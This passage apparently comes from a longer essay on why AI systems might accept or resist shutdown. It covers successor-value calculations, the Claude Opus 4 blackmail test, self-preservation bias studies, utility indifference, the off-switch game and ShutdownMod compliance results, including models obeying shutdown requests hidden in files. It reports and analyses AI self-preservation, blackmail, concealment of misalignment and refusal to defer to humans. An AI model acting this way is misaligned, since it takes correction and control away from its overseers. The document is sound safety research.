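When the probabilities are tiny, an agent may not know whether acceptance raises or lowers the chance of a successor. Suppose a successor is worth a billion units, and the agent thinks that staying silent about its misalignment raises the chance of one by one in 100 million, for an expected gain of 10 units. It has overlooked that if it admitted to being misaligned, researchers might study it and publish a description of its goals, which could lead somebody to build another AI like it. If an admission would raise the chance of a successor by one in 10 million in this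 way, silence loses 90 units overall. A huge value for the successor, U, magnifies such oversights as much as it magnifies the original estimate.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. To see why this can matter, suppose that one long shot in 1,000 has an expected value of 100 units and the rest are worthless, but an agent mistakenly values one in ten of the worthless ones at 100. For every real opportunity, about 100 worthless ones will look just as good to the agent. So when it estimates that a long shot is worth 100 units, it should expect only about 1.

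Allowing for mistakes does not always rule out acting on a long shot. If the agent's estimate were ten times as high and such estimates were only twice as likely to be mistaken, the corrected figure would still be higher. The correction prevents fanaticism only if estimates become unreliable at least as fast as they grow, as Baumann thinks the mugger's promises do. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that worries about bad evidence, faulty reasoning or trickery may explain part of the intuition against recklessness. Someone who refuses to hand over a wallet may doubt the stated probability rather than object to long shots.

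An agent can therefore base its decision on a 5 per cent estimate when it has evidence that training tends to reproduce goals like its own and that a deal would make this less likely. The comparisons of separately trained models provide some evidence, but little about unusual goals. A one-in-a-billion estimate would need far better evidence, because a much smaller error could reverse the decision.

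## Whether AI systems make this calculation

An AI that reasoned this way would accept replacement more readily if its successor shared its values. Researchers who tested this in language models found that the successor's values made some difference to the models' choices, but much less than the condition for acceptance implies.

### Replacement by a model with the same values

In May 2025, Anthropic reported one such comparison in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that a new AI system would soon replace it, and it had the means to blackmail the engineer responsible. The model used blackmail more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but it still did so in 84 per cent of runs when they stated that the replacement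 shared its values and was more capable.

An agent with purely impersonal aims should have accepted replacement if it believed those emails. If a failed attempt would have let the replacement go ahead, the model was in the museum director's position. If the replacement would do 25 per cent better than the model, the model should have stepped aside as long as it was more than 80 per cent confident that the replacement shared its values. An agent that was certain the replacement had different values would have no such reason to step aside, so changing the emails should have reversed its decision. In Anthropic's test, the rate was already 84 per cent, so the change can have raised it by at most 16 percentage points.

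This is evidence that hope for a successor had little influence on the model, but there are other explanations. The model may not have believed the emails, or may have treated the episode as fiction and acted as it thought the story required. The researchers had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and had left it no choice except blackmail or acceptance. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The company also found behaviour like blackmail difficult to produce and saw no sign of it in ordinary use.

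According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the company's "agentic misalignment" evaluation, named after a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to changes in its safety training, but it warns in a footnote that newer models may have read about the evaluation during training. A model that recognises the test may behave well only for that reason.

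Researchers also can't tell from a perfect score whether a model is influenced by its replacement's values. If the model never resorts to blackmail, giving its replacement the same values can't lower the blackmail rate any further. To detect an influence, researchers need to measure a milder response.

### Recommending one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models' recommendations about a software upgrade depended on the role they were given. In each of 1,000 invented scenarios, the models saw the test scores of a system in use and of a slightly better candidate. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted a model as biased in a scenario if it recommended keeping the existing system when it played that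 role and replacing it when it played the candidate. Thirteen models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

The researchers then told two versions of one Qwen model that the candidate was a fine-tuned version of the existing system, meaning the same model after further training. The rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent in the standard version, and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent in the version that reasons at length before answering. An agent that expected its descendants to share its aims would respond this way. The larger fall is weak evidence of such an expectation, because the reasoning version's usual rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, and just telling it "This is an evaluation" lowered the rate by 13.5 points. The sentence about fine-tuning also didn't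 mention values, which further training can change.

Models also favoured related models when the researchers used real products and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but endorsed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this preference came from knowledge of product families or from deliberate tuning. A company could train a model to praise its products without making it care about its successors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so its very low bias rate may reflect excessive deference.

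Hao and Ho's models originally showed no such favouritism toward an identical replacement, but they did after being trained to identify with something the replacement shared. Models trained to identify with their preferences approved their own shutdown in 84 per cent of answers when an identical system would take over, and in 13 per cent when the replacement was unrelated. Models trained to identify with the process currently running approved in only 11 and 5 per cent respectively, since that process would end in both cases.

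The training led these models to count certain replacements as themselves, without telling them to want a successor. A system that does so no longer gives up its survival by accepting shutdown, so survival is removed from V. This is closer to Parfit's question about duplicates than to calculating whether somebody will carry on an impersonal aim. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they could not estimate how much the rates vary between training runs.

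None of these experiments varied p_a − p_b, the amount by which acceptance would change the chance of a successor. Researchers could test whether a model makes the calculation by varying that quantity, the successor's values, and the reward for an admission one at a time. A model that uses the condition should change its answer near the break-even point, whereas one that merely favors related models would respond to the successor's values but not to p_a − p_b.

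Even then, an artificial test would leave some doubt about motives. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic explains that how much a worrying transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way there. The company focused on transcripts in which models did not mention being tested, but it considers this far from enough to show that they didn't suspect a test.

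### Utility indifference

Other researchers have tried to design agents whose acceptance of shutdown doesn't depend on a successor. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyse an agent with a shutdown button. Pressing the button switches the agent from its normal utility function to one that rewards shutting down safely. The agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed if this reward is too low, and a reason to get it pressed if the reward is too high.

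A technique from Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that neither reason arises. Let N be what the agent expects from its current plan if nobody presses the button, and let S be the value it would otherwise put on shutdown, including any hope of a successor. The designers add a correction

f = N − S

to the value of shutdown, which then comes to S + f = N. If continuing is worth 50 and shutdown followed by a possible successor is worth 4, the correction is 46. If the developers change their methods and the successor becomes impossible, S falls to 0 and the correction rises to 50. The agent expects 50 whether or not somebody presses the button, so the chance of a successor gives it no reason to welcome or oppose shutdown.

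Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent would not give up anything, however small, to make someone more or less likely to press its shutdown button. The same proof reveals a flaw. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machines and could, with slight extra effort, make them stop when its button is pressed. It won't make the effort, because although machines that keep running unsupervised make shutdown worse and so lower S, the correction rises by the same amount. The agent would therefore shut down when told to, but might leave behind other systems that don't.

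The correction also makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange plans. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so waiting for the result is worth 5 on average. The agent could arrange for tails to trigger the shutdown button. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, and the correction would make shutdown after tails worth 10 too. The agent therefore values this arrangement twice as much as waiting, although it doesn't change the odds of heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent without access to its own button might commit to destructive behaviour after bad news so that people would shut it down.

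They think treating hypothetical cases differently might fix this second fault, but that the first is harder to fix. Armstrong's own version avoids the first fault, but an agent built that way still acts on false beliefs and so accepts bad gambles. The paper concludes that nobody had yet solved even this simplified version of the problem.

### Preferences between lives of equal length

The difficulty of balancing the two rewards comes partly from assuming that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If it values a short life and a long life exactly equally, any small improvement to the long one will make it prefer the long one, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to its shutdown.

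Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint without making the person prefer it to pistachio. Similarly, in Thornley's proposal, no improvement to a long life, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

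Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. If it does nothing, it has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down early, after making 10 paperclips, and a 10 per cent chance of being shut down late, after making 20. By giving up one paperclip, it could reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent. An ordinary maximiser would do so, because this raises its expected output from 11 paperclips to 18. Thornley's agent would keep the paperclip, because giving it up would leave 9 instead of 10 if shutdown came early and 19 instead of 20 if it came late.

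If Barnett's developers offered this agent continued existence in return for admitting misalignment, that part of the offer would therefore add nothing to V. But the successor term can still matter when every option ends the agent's life at the same time. Suppose the developers will delete the agent on Friday whatever it does, but offer to pay a foundation if it admits its aims. If the agent cares about paperclips that others make after Friday, it has to compare the foundation's work with the effect of an admission on its successors, just as an ordinary maximiser would.

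This also leads to an objection, because an agent can be neutral about its own shutdown and still want to build something that outlasts it. If Thornley's agent cares about what happens after its life ends, it prefers a life that leaves behind a good paperclip-maker to an equally long one that doesn't. It may also prefer that paperclip-maker to be hard to stop. The agent that Soares and colleagues describe would merely decline to spend resources on a stopping mechanism in the machines it builds, whereas this one could have a reason to leave the mechanism out. Soares and colleagues require an agent to preserve its developers' control over any agents it creates, but Thornley's paper concentrates on the agent's own shutdown. Developers could try to train the agent not to care about events after its shutdown, though they would then have another preference to get right.

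Training an agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths is simpler than training it not to resist shutdown, because whether an action counts as resistance depends on what humans want, which is hard to teach. Developers can reward the agent less for repeatedly choosing the same length, in an environment where it can't observe or remember its earlier choices. Thornley and coauthors found that this worked well in simple agents. Such an agent has gaps in its preferences, and might fill them to avoid being left worse off by a series of trades. Thornley replies that it can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. He presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align an agent fully or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

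### Deferring to a human who may know better

An agent may also accept shutdown because it thinks a human's decision is better informed than its own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which a robot aims to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off.

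Suppose the robot assigns an 80 per cent chance to the plan being worth 10 units to the user and a 20 per cent chance to it doing 20 units of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a user who knows which case is true, she will approve the plan only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deferring therefore has an expected value 4 units higher than acting at once, even though the robot expects her to approve.

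Such a robot doesn't need to estimate p_a. It has no separate aims for a successor to inherit, and if the user cares about what happens after the shutdown, she has already taken that into account in her decision. Thorstad's point that a request to shut down is evidence against continuing depends on the same kind of concern for what humans want. A schemer with settled aims of its own learns from a refusal what the user wants, but not what would serve those aims. The game therefore gives the AI in Barnett's test no reason to accept deletion.

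Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a robot with the right motive might not defer. The result that it would defer assumes that the user's answer perfectly reveals what she wants, but she might make a mistake, lie or deceive herself. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, deferring in the example is still worth 6.8. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, it might do better to act without asking her.

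| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring, no errors | Deferring, 5% errors | Deferring, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 |

A confident robot gains so little from checking that it will act without asking if the error rate is above about 2 per cent. In Neth's example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring. The game was meant to spare developers from specifying exactly what humans want. Neth points out that they would instead have to give the robot sensible initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

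The robot may prefer not to ask even if it can hear the user's answer and still decide for itself. An agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly never expects to lose by getting free information. But an agent that follows Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, may avoid information because it might be misleading. An agent may also avoid information if it can't put precise probabilities on what the user wants, or if it doubts it will revise its beliefs properly. Neth thinks advanced systems will probably doubt this, since they are physical machines that can go wrong.

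Soares and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that an agent can be uncertain about the details of a goal that is itself mistaken. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise everybody's internal satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist people's attempts to stop it from drugging them. It would disregard their objections because its designers had made it uncertain only about what satisfies people.

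### Valuing oversight itself

An agent could instead value human control for its own sake. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures or at least report that they are broken, and preserves the programmers' control over any agents it creates. Such an agent's programmers do not have to convince it that shutdown is the best outcome.

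The simplest way to include this in the calculation is to subtract a penalty L from any option that undermines oversight. Acceptance is then better when

(p_a − p_b) × U + L > q × V

In the running example, accepting gains 4 units through successors. If an option that undermines oversight offers an even chance of 20 units, it is worth 10, so the agent accepts only if L is above 6. If the prize is 2,000 units, L has to be above 996. With a fixed penalty, the gain through successors still matters in close cases, and a large enough prize always outweighs the penalty. Soares and colleagues add that an agent with a penalty for deception still has a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. Acceptance stops depending on p_a only if the agent rules out options that undermine oversight, whatever they offer.

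Silence in Barnett's test is a different matter, because admitting misalignment helps developers oversee the system. A schemer might keep quiet to protect its successors. A corrigible agent that knew it had unwanted aims would report them, even if doing so brought no reward and removed any chance of a successor that shared those aims. It would then accept whatever the developers decided.

According to Hao and Ho's summary, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids models from pursuing self-preservation, shutdown avoidance or resource accumulation as ends in themselves. That rule would not by itself apply to the AI in this debate, which seeks survival only as a means to other goals.

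Hao and Ho also note that the Model Spec doesn't define what a model's "I" refers to, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves the question open. They argue that training will give a model some idea of itself anyway. In their experiments, this idea affected which changes a model would allow. Models that identified with their whole family of models rejected a proposal to retire the family 27 percentage points more often than before, but became more willing to let developers replace their own weights, goals or preferences. If a model's respect for oversight depends on what it counts as itself, it might therefore accept one kind of shutdown but not another.

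Current models nearly always stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a way to verify that each request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7 per cent. When models gave a reason for carrying on, it was usually unfinished work or doubt about the request. The requests didn't mention a replacement, and the researchers caution that stated reasons don't establish what motivated a model. The models that complied may have done so out of respect for oversight, or just from a habit of following instructions.

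Some models follow such instructions from anyone. In a version without verification, the researchers hid shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, where an unauthorised person might have put them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 such requests. Claude Fable 5 obeyed only one, but on one set of tasks it also failed to comply with 23 per cent of ordinary requests when it could not verify them. With verification, it complied with all the requests on those tasks.
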